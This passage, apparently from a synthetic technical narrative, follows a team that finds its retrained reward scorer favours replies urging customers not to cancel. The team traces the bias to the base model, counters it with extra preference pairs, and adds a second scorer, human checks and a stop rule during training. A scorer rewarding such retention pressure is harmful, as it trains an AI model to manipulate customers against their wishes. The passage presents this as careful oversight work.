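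The retrained scorer agrees with 80% of 600 choices made by real customers, compared with 82% for the version with the stranger's adapter, a difference that could be chance. In pair tests, it prefers replies urging the customer to stay in 61% of cases, above the 55% limit the team had set. A second copy trained with a new seed gives 60%, while an otherwise identical scorer on another base gives 51%, so the original base is the likely source of the preference.

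The team adds 2,000 preference pairs about cancellation instead of switching to the twin, whose base is unsigned and has a poorly documented history. The added pairs reduce the preference to 54%. With 784 test pairs, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true figure could be as high as 57.5%.

Given that result, the team approves only restricted use, a single run of 300 steps on its own prompts, and has the twin check a sample of the responses. The twin is wrong on 132 of the 600 customer choices and the main scorer on 120. Both are wrong on 60, compared with about 26 if their errors were independent. Because the twin would miss half of the main scorer's mistakes, the team also has people compare 100 pairs of replies at every checkpoint. The run stops early if the share of replies to cancellation requests that urge the customer to stay rises from 5% at the start to more than 10%.
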